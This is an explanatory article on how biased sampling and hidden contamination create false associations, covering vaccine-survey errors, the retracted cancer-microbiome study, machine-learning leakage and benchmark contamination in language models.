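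Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that selection differed between these groups. People who take ACE inhibitors have conditions that put them at high risk from COVID-19, so they had more reason than most to use the app. People with symptoms may also have been more likely to remember to file a report. Together, these tendencies could create a positive association. Restricting the data to tested users selects the sample a second time. If high-risk patients could get a test with milder symptoms, for example, fewer of them would test positive. The app study's researchers found that non-random sampling was enough to explain their result.

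That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the measure of infection changed along with the sample. ACE inhibitors commonly cause a dry cough, so an outcome based on symptoms, unlike one based on test results, could make the drugs look harmful even in a perfect random sample.

### Why the conclusions can fail even within the sample

Results from an unrepresentative sample are sometimes correct for the people in it, and people often defend such samples on those grounds. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical government that opens free fitness centres and measures the benefits with an online survey, which mainly well-off people answer. The centres do little for these people, who can already afford to exercise, and much more for the poor. The survey may correctly measure the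 effect on those who answered it, but it will understate the effect on the country as a whole.

Collider bias is worse because the association it creates is wrong even about the people in the sample. The 900 tested people who were not health workers were in the sample because they were ill, and they would have been just as ill if they had been health workers. The 90-point gap accurately describes who is in the test records, but it isn't the effect of occupation on anyone.

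### What a larger sample does to the error

*Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an identity that separates the effect of sample size from the effect of selection. In a population of N people, let Yᵢ be the value for person i, such as 1 for vaccinated and 0 for unvaccinated. Let Rᵢ be 1 if the data include person i and 0 otherwise, and let n be the number of people included.

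The covariance of R and Y is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The product RᵢYᵢ is Yᵢ for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, so its average over the population is n/N times the sample mean. The average of R is n/N. It follows that

covariance of R and Y = (n/N) × (sample mean − population mean).

The covariance also equals the correlation between R and Y, written ρ, times their standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √((n/N) × (1 − n/N)), and σ is the standard deviation of Y. Putting these in and dividing by n/N gives

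sample mean − population mean = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It measures how strongly inclusion in the data correlates with the value being measured. The square root grows as the sample covers a smaller share of the population, and σ measures how much the value varies between people. Because the identity is pure algebra, it holds for any sample whose recorded values are correct.

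In a simple random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance and is typically about 1/√N. The population size then nearly cancels out, and the error is about σ/√n, the usual formula. This is why a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. But when people decide whether to take part, ρ doesn't shrink as the population grows, and the error depends on the share of the population in the sample.

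Even a very small ρ can cause a large error. The United States has about 255 million adults. If half of them are vaccinated and a survey reaches 250,000, the square root is about 32 and σ is 0.5. A ρ of 0.01 then produces an error of 16 percentage points, the error expected from a random sample of ten people. Statisticians call this an effective sample size of ten. If ρ stayed at 0.01, the survey would need about 23 million responses to match a random sample of 1,000.

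In practice even that might not help, because ρ can grow with the sample. Suppose vaccinated people are twice as likely as unvaccinated people to answer. A survey of this half-vaccinated country will find that two thirds of adults are vaccinated, whether it sends out one million invitations or ten million. The extra responses only narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure, so, as Meng points out, more data makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

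Meng applied the identity to a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election and found that its estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400 people, a 99.98% reduction in effective sample size. He also compares a 1% survey with a 60% response rate to a self-reported data set that covers 80% of the population. Which one to trust depends on ρ. With a ρ of 0.05, the self-reported data set would be only as accurate as about 1,600 random responses, however many millions of people it contained. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) similarly concludes that, for data that accumulate passively in complex social systems, adding more data is a very inefficient way to make up for poor sampling.

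### When 250,000 responses were worth fewer than ten

Researchers can seldom calculate ρ because that requires knowing the population average, which is what their surveys are meant to estimate. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the CDC's count of adults who had received a first dose.

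| Survey | Where respondents came from | Responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | active Facebook users | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | households whose phone number or email address the Census Bureau had | about 75,000 a wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | a standing panel that Ipsos recruits by postal address | about 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

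In April 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A conventional 95% confidence interval for the survey would extend only about a quarter of a percentage point on each side of its estimate. The Axios-Ipsos survey's intervals were much wider, but they contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves.

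The surveys overestimated vaccination partly because college graduates were more likely to be vaccinated and more likely to answer. The Delphi-Facebook survey did not weight by education, so adults without a college degree were still underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points after weighting. But the Census Household Pulse weighted by education and race and still overestimated vaccination by more than 10 points. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only the Facebook survey's age and gender categories. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey's own estimate for that period was 11 points too high. Most of the difference between the two errors must therefore have come from something other than the weighting.

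Recruitment may not have been the only cause of the error. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped design and run the Facebook survey, point out in *Big data, big problems* that the surveys asked different questions. Axios-Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, and offered "Yes, I have" as one of several answers. The larger surveys asked people directly whether they were vaccinated, which may have led some unvaccinated people to say yes. When answers are wrong, a ρ calculated from the total error combines the effects of selection and misreporting. The effective sample size still describes how far off the survey was, but no longer identifies the cause.

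Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Two of the three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the CDC figure. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison in India. The Facebook survey there typically had 25,000 weekly responses and an error of 39 points, which made it only as accurate as a random sample of 2 people. A telephone survey of about 2,700 randomly chosen people did better, but it was still off by 16 points, making it as accurate as a random sample of 9.

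### From averages to associations

Meng's identity gives the error in a sample's average of one variable. To find the error in the gap between two groups' averages, we can apply the identity to each group and subtract the second error from the first. If a survey overstates vaccination by 17 points among both men and women, the gap it finds between them is correct.

In the health-worker example, the errors in the two averages do not cancel. The sample includes every health worker, so the error for that group is zero. Among the 9,000 other people, everyone with severe illness is tested and no one else is, so ρ is 1. The square root is √(8,100/900) = 3 and σ is 0.3, so the error is 1 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, which accounts for the entire false 90-point gap. Selection preserves an association when it distorts both averages by the same amount, and a large sample does not ensure that.

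The Facebook survey was much better at comparisons than at averages. Yang and colleagues calculate that from February to May 2021 it was typically as accurate as about 15 random responses for the share of US adults vaccinated, but as accurate as about 10,000 for the weekly change in that share and about 2,000 for the gap between men and women. It correctly found that women were more likely to be vaccinated, though it understated the difference by about 3 points. Reinhart and Tibshirani found that on 27 March, one of the survey's worst dates, ranking states by vaccination rate as accurately would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people.

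Even these effective sample sizes can make the survey look more accurate than it was. The typical error in the weekly change was 0.7 percentage points, but vaccination was rising by only about 3 points a week, so the survey overstated the pace by roughly a fifth. Over several months, such errors added up to the large overestimate that Bradley and colleagues found.

A model by Reinhart and Tibshirani shows how this can happen without any change in people's willingness to respond. Half of the adults in the model are keen on both vaccines and surveys. They are twice as likely as the others to be vaccinated at any given time and four times as likely to respond. The survey's estimate is then 1.2 times the true rate. When 15% of people are vaccinated, the estimate is 18%, and when 60% are vaccinated, it is 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, and ρ grows too. Reinhart and Tibshirani are therefore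 right that a rising ρ doesn't prove that sampling is getting worse, and that a survey like theirs can show when and where vaccination is speeding up, but Bradley and colleagues are right that such a survey exaggerates the size of the increase.

### When selection does no harm

Random sampling addresses the source of the problem by making a person's selection independent of everything else about them. But people who are selected can decline to take part. About half of the people Axios-Ipsos invited responded, a high rate for a survey, and the Indian telephone poll shows that a random list of names does not guarantee an accurate result.

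*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) emphasises that randomly assigning a treatment does not solve the problem of biased sampling. Suppose that a trial gives a useless drug to 1,000 patients and a placebo to another 1,000, and 200 patients in each group get worse. If the drug causes nausea, and half of the patients who get worse on it leave the trial, 11% of the remaining drug patients will have got worse, compared with 20% of the placebo patients.

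A causal graph can help researchers work out whether selection matters for their question. They add a variable S, which is 1 for people in the data, and draw arrows to it from everything that affects inclusion. For the probability of Y given X, the result that Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl proved is simple. An analyst can recover it from the selected data if and only if Y is independent of S given X, in which case

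P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(Y | X).

*Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022) illustrates the result with three cases in which X causes Y and selection depends on X, on Y, or on both. Only selection on X alone is harmless. If the authorities had tested all the health workers and a random tenth of everyone else, health workers would have made up more than half of the people tested, far more than their share of the population. But about 10% of each group would have been severely ill, so the comparison between the groups would still have been right.

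Selection on Y alone distorts the probabilities but leaves the odds ratio unchanged, because the selection factor in the formula for Berkson's paradox is then 1. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, where they deliberately recruit many people with a disease and a limited number without it. This method fails if exposed and unexposed people with the disease have different chances of entering the study.

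Outside information can rescue some other cases. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) uses a definition of recovery that combines selected data on some variables with unbiased data on others. For example, suppose that occupation X affects income Y, that education Z affects both, and that only education affects who answers a survey. If a census gives the education levels of people in each occupation, an analyst can calculate

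P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, Z, S = 1) × P(Z | X),

taking the first factor from the survey and the second from the census.

Recovering a causal effect from selected data alone is harder. *Causal inference to detect selection bias in road safety epidemiology* (2016) gives a condition by Bareinboim and Tian, which roughly requires that neither the outcome nor any of its causes other than the treatment influences inclusion in the data. The condition fails in all three graphs the paper considers. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) notes that if the outcome directly affects inclusion, no correction is possible without stronger assumptions about the form of the equations. The outcome affects inclusion in many medical data sets, since sick people are more likely to have medical records.

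### Weighting and external data

The most common correction is to weight each person by one divided by their probability of inclusion. Suppose the authorities had also tested a random 5% of the 8,100 mildly ill people who were not health workers. That would add 405 people to the records, and the share of severe cases among recorded non-health workers would fall from 100% to 69%. Each of the 405 represents 20 people, so counting each of them 20 times gives 8,100 mild cases and 900 severe ones, which is the correct severe share of 10%.

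This works only if everyone has some chance of inclusion. In the original example, mildly ill people outside health care had no chance, and weighting cannot account for people who are missing altogether. The analyst must also know the probabilities or model them correctly, and cannot confirm from the selected data that the model is right. Griffith and colleagues note that researchers could model who was tested in UK Biobank from participants' recorded characteristics, but would lack key predictors such as symptoms and willingness to seek care.

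Weighting also reduces precision, since a few people with large weights can dominate the result. The weights in the Census Household Pulse reduced the precision of its 75,000 responses to that of about 16,000. This loss would have been worthwhile if the weights had removed the bias, but they didn't.

When researchers have no data on the people outside their sample, they can sometimes get inclusion probabilities from other sources. In *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias*, Learoyd, Nicholas and colleagues (2024) studied COVID-19 patients at a hospital trust in south London during the first wave. After adjustment for age, sex, deprivation and medical history, Black patients had a death rate 0.63 times that of White patients (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.00), whereas studies of the wider population had found a higher death rate among Black people than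 among White people.

In national records, 0.24% of Black adults who did not die of COVID-19 had been in hospital with it, compared with 0.13% of White adults. The hospital sample therefore contained relatively many Black survivors, which made the death rate among Black patients look low. When the researchers weighted the sample using the national figures and assumed that 90% of those who died had been in hospital, the ratio rose to 1.06.

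The new confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 2.00, so it still includes the original estimate of 0.63. The correction removed the evidence that Black patients were at lower risk, but it did not establish what their risk was. The assumption that 90% of deaths occurred in hospital was also too high, since in London data the share was 72% to 82%. Changing that figure for everyone made little difference. But when the researchers assumed that dying patients from ethnic minorities were less likely than White ones to reach hospital, the estimated risks for those minorities rose considerably. The researchers had no direct data to test that assumption.

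### Bounds and distributional assumptions

If researchers cannot estimate the probabilities of inclusion, they can ask how much selection it would take to change their conclusion. For example, if the odds ratio in a sample is 0.5 and the selection factor in the formula for Berkson's paradox could plausibly be anywhere between 0.4 and 1, the odds ratio in the population must be between 0.5 and 1.25. The exposure might then be protective, as it appears in the sample, or it might be slightly harmful. This conclusion depends on the range assumed for the selection factor, and researchers need to know how people got into the data to choose a believable one.

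Griffith and colleagues applied this kind of search to a report that smokers were less likely to have COVID-19. They assumed that smoking had no effect and tried many combinations of selection strengths. In 40% of the combinations, selection alone produced an odds ratio above 2 or below 0.5. Quite ordinary selection could therefore have produced a large association, but the 40% figure depends on which combinations they tried, so it is not the probability that the report was wrong.

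Another check is to see whether the disease is associated in the sample with a factor that cannot affect it. If it is, selection is a likely reason. Researchers can also compare the sample with the population on characteristics such as age and education. Passing these checks is reassuring but not conclusive, because selection may depend on something nobody measured.

The most ambitious approach is to assume that the data follow a distribution of a known shape. Suppose a school reveals only the exam marks above 60. If marks in the whole school follow a bell curve, the shape of the part above 60 determines the mean and spread of the whole curve. Qiu and colleagues use this idea to prove that analysts can recover average causal effects even when the outcome influences selection, if there are no unmeasured confounders and the distributions belong to certain families.

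They tested their method on records of body mass index and diabetes from All of Us, a large American health study. They invented the outcome so that they would know the true effect and could ensure that their assumptions held. After selection had cut 10,000 records to about 2,500, the method gave much better estimates than methods that ignored selection, but it did not remove all the bias. With a real outcome, nobody would know whether the assumptions held, because the selected data cannot show the shape of the missing part.

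## How does hidden contamination create false associations?

Weighting can correct for biased sampling only if the recorded values are right, and contamination makes them wrong. Contamination is anything in the data that comes from a source other than the one being measured, such as bacteria from a technician's skin that get into a tissue sample. It creates a false association when it affects one group more than another.

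### Unequal contamination

Suppose researchers test 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy people for a microbe that none of them carries. The patients' samples go to a laboratory with a contaminated reagent, and 30% of them pick up the microbe. The healthy people's samples go to a cleaner laboratory, where 5% do.

| | Microbe detected | Not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 300 | 700 |
| Healthy people | 50 | 950 |

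The odds ratio is (300/700) / (50/950), or about 8. As with biased sampling, neither a larger study nor a second study using the same two laboratories would correct the error.

If both laboratories contaminated 30% of their samples, the odds ratio would be 1. Equal contamination doesn't create an association, but it does weaken a real one. Suppose 20% of patients and 5% of healthy people really carry the microbe, for an odds ratio of 4.75. If contamination affects a random 30% of all samples, the laboratories will detect the microbe in 44% of patients and 33.5% of healthy people, and the odds ratio will fall to about 1.6.

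Contamination does the most damage when samples contain very little of what researchers are looking for. In *Biodiversity and biogeography of the multi-kingdom cancer microbiome*, Dohlman, Mjelle and colleagues (2026) mixed human DNA with DNA from known microbes, in ratios from 1:1 down to one part in 100 million. Despite sterile handling, skin bacteria they had not added turned up in nearly all the mixtures. As the added microbes became scarcer, these contaminants generally made up a larger share of the microbial DNA. Most tumours contain so few microbes, if any, that they resemble the mixtures with the least microbial DNA.

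### A microbial signature for every cancer?

In March 2020, Gregory Poore, Rob Knight and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 32 of 33 cancer types each had a distinctive mixture of microbes. They had searched 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of DNA and RNA sequences from cancer patients. Most of their classifiers, programs that learn to sort cases into categories, were 95% to 100% accurate. For 20 cancer types, the classifiers used microbial DNA from patients' blood, which raised hopes of a simple blood test. Knight co-founded a company, Micronoma, to develop one. According to MDedge's *The Long, Controversial Search for a ‘Cancer Microbiome’*, the company had raised $17.5 million by August 2023 and had received a US Food and Drug Administration designation that speeds up clinical trials.

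A model can easily achieve high accuracy for a rare cancer. Adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, accounted for 79 of about 18,000 samples, so a model that never diagnosed it would be right 99.6% of the time. In *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023) found that after the strictest decontamination, only 5 of the 33 models that distinguished one cancer from all the others were significantly more accurate than a model that never diagnosed that cancer.

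The collection was also prone to unequal contamination. Dohlman, Arguijo Mendoza and colleagues showed that each sequencing centre, the institution that read the DNA, left a distinct signature of contaminants. Gihawi and colleagues point out in their letter that the centres were closely linked to particular cancers. A classifier could therefore appear to identify a cancer when it had only identified the centre. Poore and co-authors tried to remove the differences between centres, but their correction made matters worse.

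### Human DNA counted as bacterial

Sequencing machines read DNA in short fragments called reads. Poore and co-authors took the reads that did not match a reference human genome and compared them with a database of 59,974 microbial genomes. They counted a read as bacterial if it matched a bacterial genome.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, explain how this procedure misidentified human DNA as bacterial. Many human reads fail to match the reference genome, for example because they are of poor quality or come from a part of the genome that the reference lacks. When Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads with a more complete human genome, they found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample, depending on the cancer. Many of the bacterial genomes in the database were unfinished drafts, and some included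 stretches of human DNA that other researchers had mislabelled as bacterial. Because the database did not include the human genome, a leftover human read could match a mislabelled stretch but had no correct entry to match.

The critics repeated the search on 156 bladder cancer samples, using only finished bacterial genomes and including the human genome in the database. The three genera (groups of related species) that had seemed most abundant almost disappeared.

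| Genus | Average reads per sample, 2020 study | Average reads per sample, re-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| *Streptococcus* | 560,000 | 36 |
| *Mycobacterium* | 411,000 | 6 |
| *Staphylococcus* | 241,000 | 266 |

They also reproduced the error in a single bladder tumour, in which the 2020 study had counted 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads and the re-analysis had found one. They compared the tumour's leftover reads with all the *Streptococcus* genomes publicly available in 2016, including drafts, and got more than 1.4 million matches. About 98% of the matching reads also matched the human genome. Adding the human genome to the database cut the number of matches to 10,792. Because this test changed nothing else in the analysis, it is much stronger evidence about the cause of the error than a comparison of two finished studies.

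Misread human DNA explains why tumours seemed full of bacteria, but it does not fully explain how classifiers could tell one cancer from another, because every sample contained human DNA. The amount of misread DNA would also have to differ between cancers, or the data would have to contain some other clue to the cancer type.

### How the cancer type got into the data

The other clue came from normalization, which adjusts raw counts to make samples from different sources comparable. Poore and co-authors used a tool called Voom, then corrected for technical differences such as the sequencing centre.

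Voom was designed for measuring gene activity in a single organism, where most counts are above zero. In its standard form, it adds 0.5 to each count, divides by the sample's total in millions, and takes the base-2 logarithm. A microbe that is absent from two samples, with no reads in either, can therefore get different values, about −1 in a sample with one million total reads and about −2 in one with two million.

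Correcting for the sequencing centre can make this worse. Suppose one centre handled every sample of a particular cancer, and the correction lowers all of that centre's values by 0.01. A microbe that nobody has will then have a slightly lower value in that cancer than in any other. This happens even if the correction doesn't use the cancer type, because all the samples of that cancer came from the same centre. Gihawi and colleagues could not identify the exact step that went wrong, but they could compare the data before and after normalization.

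The clearest example is *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses that infect shrimp and other crustaceans. It was the most important feature in the model for adrenocortical carcinoma. In the raw data, only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from the virus, and it had just two. After normalization, however, 71 of the 79 adrenocortical carcinoma samples had exactly the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low. A rule that flagged every sample at or below this value would find 90% of these cancers with very few false alarms.

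In reply to an early version of this criticism, Poore and co-authors said that the differences in the virus's normalized values, about 0.006, were insignificant. But the kind of classifier they used can draw a dividing line anywhere, so even a tiny difference can separate the samples if it is consistent.

The critics tested whether these artificial tags could explain the classifiers' performance in general. They selected samples and genera for which every raw count was zero, so a classifier could learn nothing from the raw data. They replaced the zeros with the normalized values from the 2020 study and ran that study's code on 12,803 tumours and 66 genera. Across 32 cancer types, the median sensitivity (the share of tumours of a given type that the classifier found) was 0.94, and the median specificity (the share of other tumours that it ruled out) was 0.90. For 14 of the 32 types, the new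 classifiers performed at least as well as the originals on a standard measure that combines sensitivity and specificity.

All of this performance must have come from normalization. The test does not prove that the raw counts contained no information about cancer, and the original researchers based much of their defence on those counts.

### The defence and the retraction

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) replied for the original team in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They pointed out that they had not given the normalization program any information about cancer type. This reply is weak because they had given it the centre each sample came from.

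A better argument came from classifiers trained separately on the samples from each of seven centres. Within a centre, the raw counts predicted cancer type about as well as the normalized ones, and the two kinds of classifier relied on similar genera. Differences between centres cannot explain this result. But a centre may process different cancers in different months or receive them from different hospitals, and the raw counts still included misread human DNA. The classifiers may therefore have distinguished the cancers by something other than microbes living in the tumours.

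The team also found human sequences in only about 1% of the genomes in their original database, but a few contaminated genomes can still produce many false matches. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* that the mislabelled stretches often recur many times in the human genome, so a single one can attract tens of thousands of human reads. The team attributed the critics' much lower read counts to a newer human reference genome, which had not existed in 2020. That affects whether the team could have avoided the error, but not whether the reads were bacterial. The share of all reads that the team classified as microbial fell from 2.5% in the 2020 paper to 0.08% in a 2022 paper that filtered out more human DNA.

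Finally, Sepich-Poore and colleagues applied the critics' own method to more than 15,000 samples, kept only genera known to live in humans, and still found differences between cancers. In a separate analysis, they assembled nearly complete genomes of hundreds of such species from the reads. This is good evidence that microbial DNA was in the test tubes, but it doesn't show how the DNA got there, because the people who handle samples carry the same kinds of bacteria.

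*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024. Retraction Watch reported that it had 610 citations by then. According to the retraction notice, expert reviewers considered both the criticisms and the reply, and confirmed that the data no longer supported some of the paper's conclusions. All the authors agreed to the retraction, although some had said four months earlier that their original conclusion was valid.

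More than a dozen other studies had used the same data. One predicted breast cancer survival partly from *Methanothermus*, a microbe that lives in deep-sea hydrothermal vents. Another predicted prognosis and drug response. In December 2025, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025), in *Retraction Note*, retracted it because they could not reproduce their results with an updated method. All these studies had inherited the same faults, so they were not independent support for the cancer microbiome, though they may have looked like it.

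### Which tumours do contain microbes?

The Johns Hopkins University group that had helped expose the errors later counted microbial reads in all 5,734 whole-genome samples in the collection, which covered 25 cancer types. Ge and colleagues posted the results as a preprint in 2024 and published the final version in *Science Translational Medicine* in September 2025. ecancer reported that half of the microbial read counts in the retracted study were at least 56 times as high as the new counts, and 5% were more than 9,000 times as high.

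Removing contaminants this aggressively might also remove real microbes, but the search still found human papillomavirus, a known cause of cervical cancer. In the preprint, 50 of 64 cervical tumours had more than 1,000 reads from a strain of the virus, compared with one of 66 non-tumour samples from the same group of patients.

The Johns Hopkins group also found errors in a 2022 study that had linked mixtures of fungi to many cancers. One sample had appeared to contain about 650,000 reads from the fungus *Trichosporon asahii*. When the group compared all of the sample's reads with the fungus's published genome, 99.99% of the matches fell on one stretch of 80 DNA letters, in a genome of millions. Most of that stretch was identical to an artificial sequence that laboratories attach to DNA before reading it, and someone had left it in the published genome by mistake.

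Two later studies used a British collection, the 100,000 Genomes Project. In *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*, Gihawi, Wood and Clark (2025) examined 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer and found that only colorectal tumours had clearly distinct microbial communities. Dohlman and colleagues analysed 16,369 tumours and could not distinguish microbial signals from background contamination in most cancer types, but they did find microbial communities in tumours of the mouth and digestive tract. The two studies share a data source, so they aren't fully independent, but together with the Johns Hopkins work they make a strong case against the claim that nearly every cancer has a distinctive microbiome. They don't cast doubt on the links between microbes and particular cancers that researchers had already found by other means.

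### Leakage between training and test data

Researchers normally judge a classifier by testing it on cases left out of its training. The shrimp virus model passed this test because the normalization had tagged the training and test samples the same way. This is an example of leakage, in which information about the answer enters a model's inputs, or test data enter its training.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome, caused by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The paper sorts leakage into eight types.

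| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers test a model on the cases they used to train it |
| Shared pre-processing | They fill in missing values using training and test cases together |
| Shared feature selection | They use all the cases to choose the most predictive inputs |
| Duplicates | The same scan appears in the training set and the test set |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from the use of drugs that treat it |
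| Data from the future | A forecasting model trains on events later than those it has to predict |
| Related cases | Images of one patient's tissue appear in both sets |
| Biased test set | Researchers test a model in one region and make claims about others |

The last type is broader than the usual meaning of leakage, since no information passes between the two sets. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also inflates estimates of how well a model will perform.

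Contamination is easy to overlook when researchers select features using both the training and test data. Suppose that they have 20 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 yes-or-no measurements that are all as random as coin tosses. By chance, about 13 of the measurements will match the diagnosis in at least 17 of the 20 patients. If the researchers pick out these 13 and then set aside 10 random patients as a test set, each measurement will match, on average, at least 85% of the test patients' diagnoses, because those diagnoses were used to choose it. It will match, on average, only half of the diagnoses of new patients.

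Leakage can also change which method seems best. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers in which complex machine-learning models had predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Another used stand-ins for the outcome as inputs. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression in any of the four.

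Their 2023 article counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running tally, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews, when they last updated it in May 2024. They suggest in AI as Normal Technology's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that even this is a vast underestimate, because reviewers who look systematically often find leakage in most of the studies they sample.

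They are probably right that the true number is higher, since most fields have had no such review. But the tally can't show what share of all machine-learning studies have the problem, because it includes only reviews that found errors, and the rates in those reviews vary widely, from 156 of 171 papers in a review of legal research to 3 of 15 in one medical review.

### Test questions in training data

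Large language models learn from text from the internet, which often includes the questions and answers of the benchmarks that developers use to test them. A high score may then reflect memorized answers more than skill.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2026) trained dozens of small language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a 5,000-problem mathematics test. Up to 10 copies made little difference to the scores, but at about 100 copies they jumped close to the maximum. On problems with new wording or numbers, the contaminated models did no better than models that had never seen the test, because they had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could use elsewhere.

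Those models had at most 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training, which is tiny by current standards. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect on a model with about seven billion. The researchers trained one copy of the model further on 15,000 ordinary examples, and another on 10,000 ordinary examples and three repetitions of six benchmarks, for a total of 13,735 examples. Average accuracy on those benchmarks was 42.5% for the first copy and 53.3% for the second. Accuracy rose from 22% to 40% on one set of competition problems but stayed at 77.5% on another.

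Developers try to prevent this by deleting training text that closely matches test questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) found that these filters miss items with the same content as a test question but different wording. Training on these items also raised scores on other questions from the same benchmark, by about as much as training on exact copies, but did not help on related benchmarks. So although a model that fails on reworded questions has probably memorised the originals, one that passes may still have benefited from contamination.

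Contamination affects the most capable models too. SWE-bench Verified was a widely used benchmark of 500 programming tasks based on real faults in public software. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. The company had tested three leading models of the time, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's solution or specific details of the problem.

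OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required an option called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the option. OpenAI's evidence shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but the company did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

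Benchmark contamination can also create false associations between training methods and ability. In 2025, several research groups reported that some language models got better at mathematics even when the training program rewarded their answers at random. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) observes that these gains appeared mainly in Qwen2.5 models and seldom in others such as Llama. The paper found signs that Qwen2.5's training data included the benchmarks, so its scores on them do not reliably show what random rewards achieve. It proposes testing models on new arithmetic problems generated by a program.

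As with microbes, contamination distorts comparisons most when it affects some models more than others. If it added five points to every model's score, the ranking would not change. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites research showing that inflated scores do not always change a ranking, but also that the same overlap with training data helps some models more than others. It adds that a recently published test set may still be contaminated. Its questions may be reworded versions of old ones.

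### Checks that would have caught these faults

The simplest check on contamination is a negative control, a test in which any positive result must be an error. For microbes, this is usually a blank, a tube with no tissue that goes through the same chemicals, machines and handling as the real samples. In the experiment by Dohlman and colleagues, the skin bacteria also appeared in the blanks, which confirmed that they were contaminants. Samples of pure human DNA contained small traces of the microbes that the researchers had added to other tubes. The researchers used these traces to set a threshold below which they would treat a signal as background.

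Laboratories have to process blanks alongside the original samples, so researchers who reuse old data may not have any. Dohlman and colleagues therefore also looked for species that were about equally common in every type of cancer, since a contaminant can turn up anywhere but a colon bacterium should not be common in brain tumours. This method finds contamination well when it affects all samples alike. It could miss the kind that creates false associations, where the contaminant comes from a laboratory that handled mostly one type of cancer.

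Negative controls can test data analysis as well as laboratory work. Dohlman and colleagues ran computer-generated human DNA through the older method of removing human reads, which left about 5 million reads, and through their new method, which left none. A similar test in 2020 would have shown that many human reads were getting through, and running the classifiers on genera with no reads would have revealed the fault in the normalization.

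Checking which features a model relies on can also help reveal errors. Besides the shrimp virus, the top features in the cancer models included a bacterium that causes disease in coral and a virus of grapevines. An implausible feature doesn't prove an error, but in this case it led the critics to look for one. Finding only plausible features would not have ruled out error, since human DNA was also misidentified as familiar bacteria such as *Streptococcus*.

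Shuffling the labels is a good way to detect leakage. Researchers randomly reassign the diagnoses among the patients and repeat the whole analysis. Without leakage, its accuracy should be no better than guessing. In the example of 10,000 random measurements, accuracy would still appear to be at least 85%, because the selection step would find new chance matches. Researchers have to shuffle the diagnoses before that step, because if they shuffle them afterwards, accuracy will fall to about 50% and the leak will go unnoticed.

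Sepich-Poore and colleagues shuffled the cancer-type labels, and their classifiers became much worse, which they took as strong evidence against bias from normalization. But shuffling labels across all the samples breaks the link between cancer type and sequencing centre as well as any link between cancer type and microbes, so it cannot show which link a classifier was using. Shuffling only among samples from the same centre would keep the link with the centre, so a classifier that still did well would have to be relying on the centre.

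Researchers can also split the data by source, training a model on some centres and testing it on others. Clues specific to one centre then no longer help the model on the test data. Splitting by hospital does the same for X-ray models that rely on hospital markers, and splitting by patient keeps images of one person from appearing in both the training and test data. A split by centre will not reveal a fault that all the centres share, such as human DNA in the reference database. It is also impossible if one centre handled every case of a disease, because researchers then cannot separate the effects of the disease from those of the centre.

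Researchers who collect their own samples can avoid that situation by randomly assigning the samples to laboratories, machines and days. Some samples will still pick up contaminants, but on average the patients' samples will pick up no more than anyone else's.

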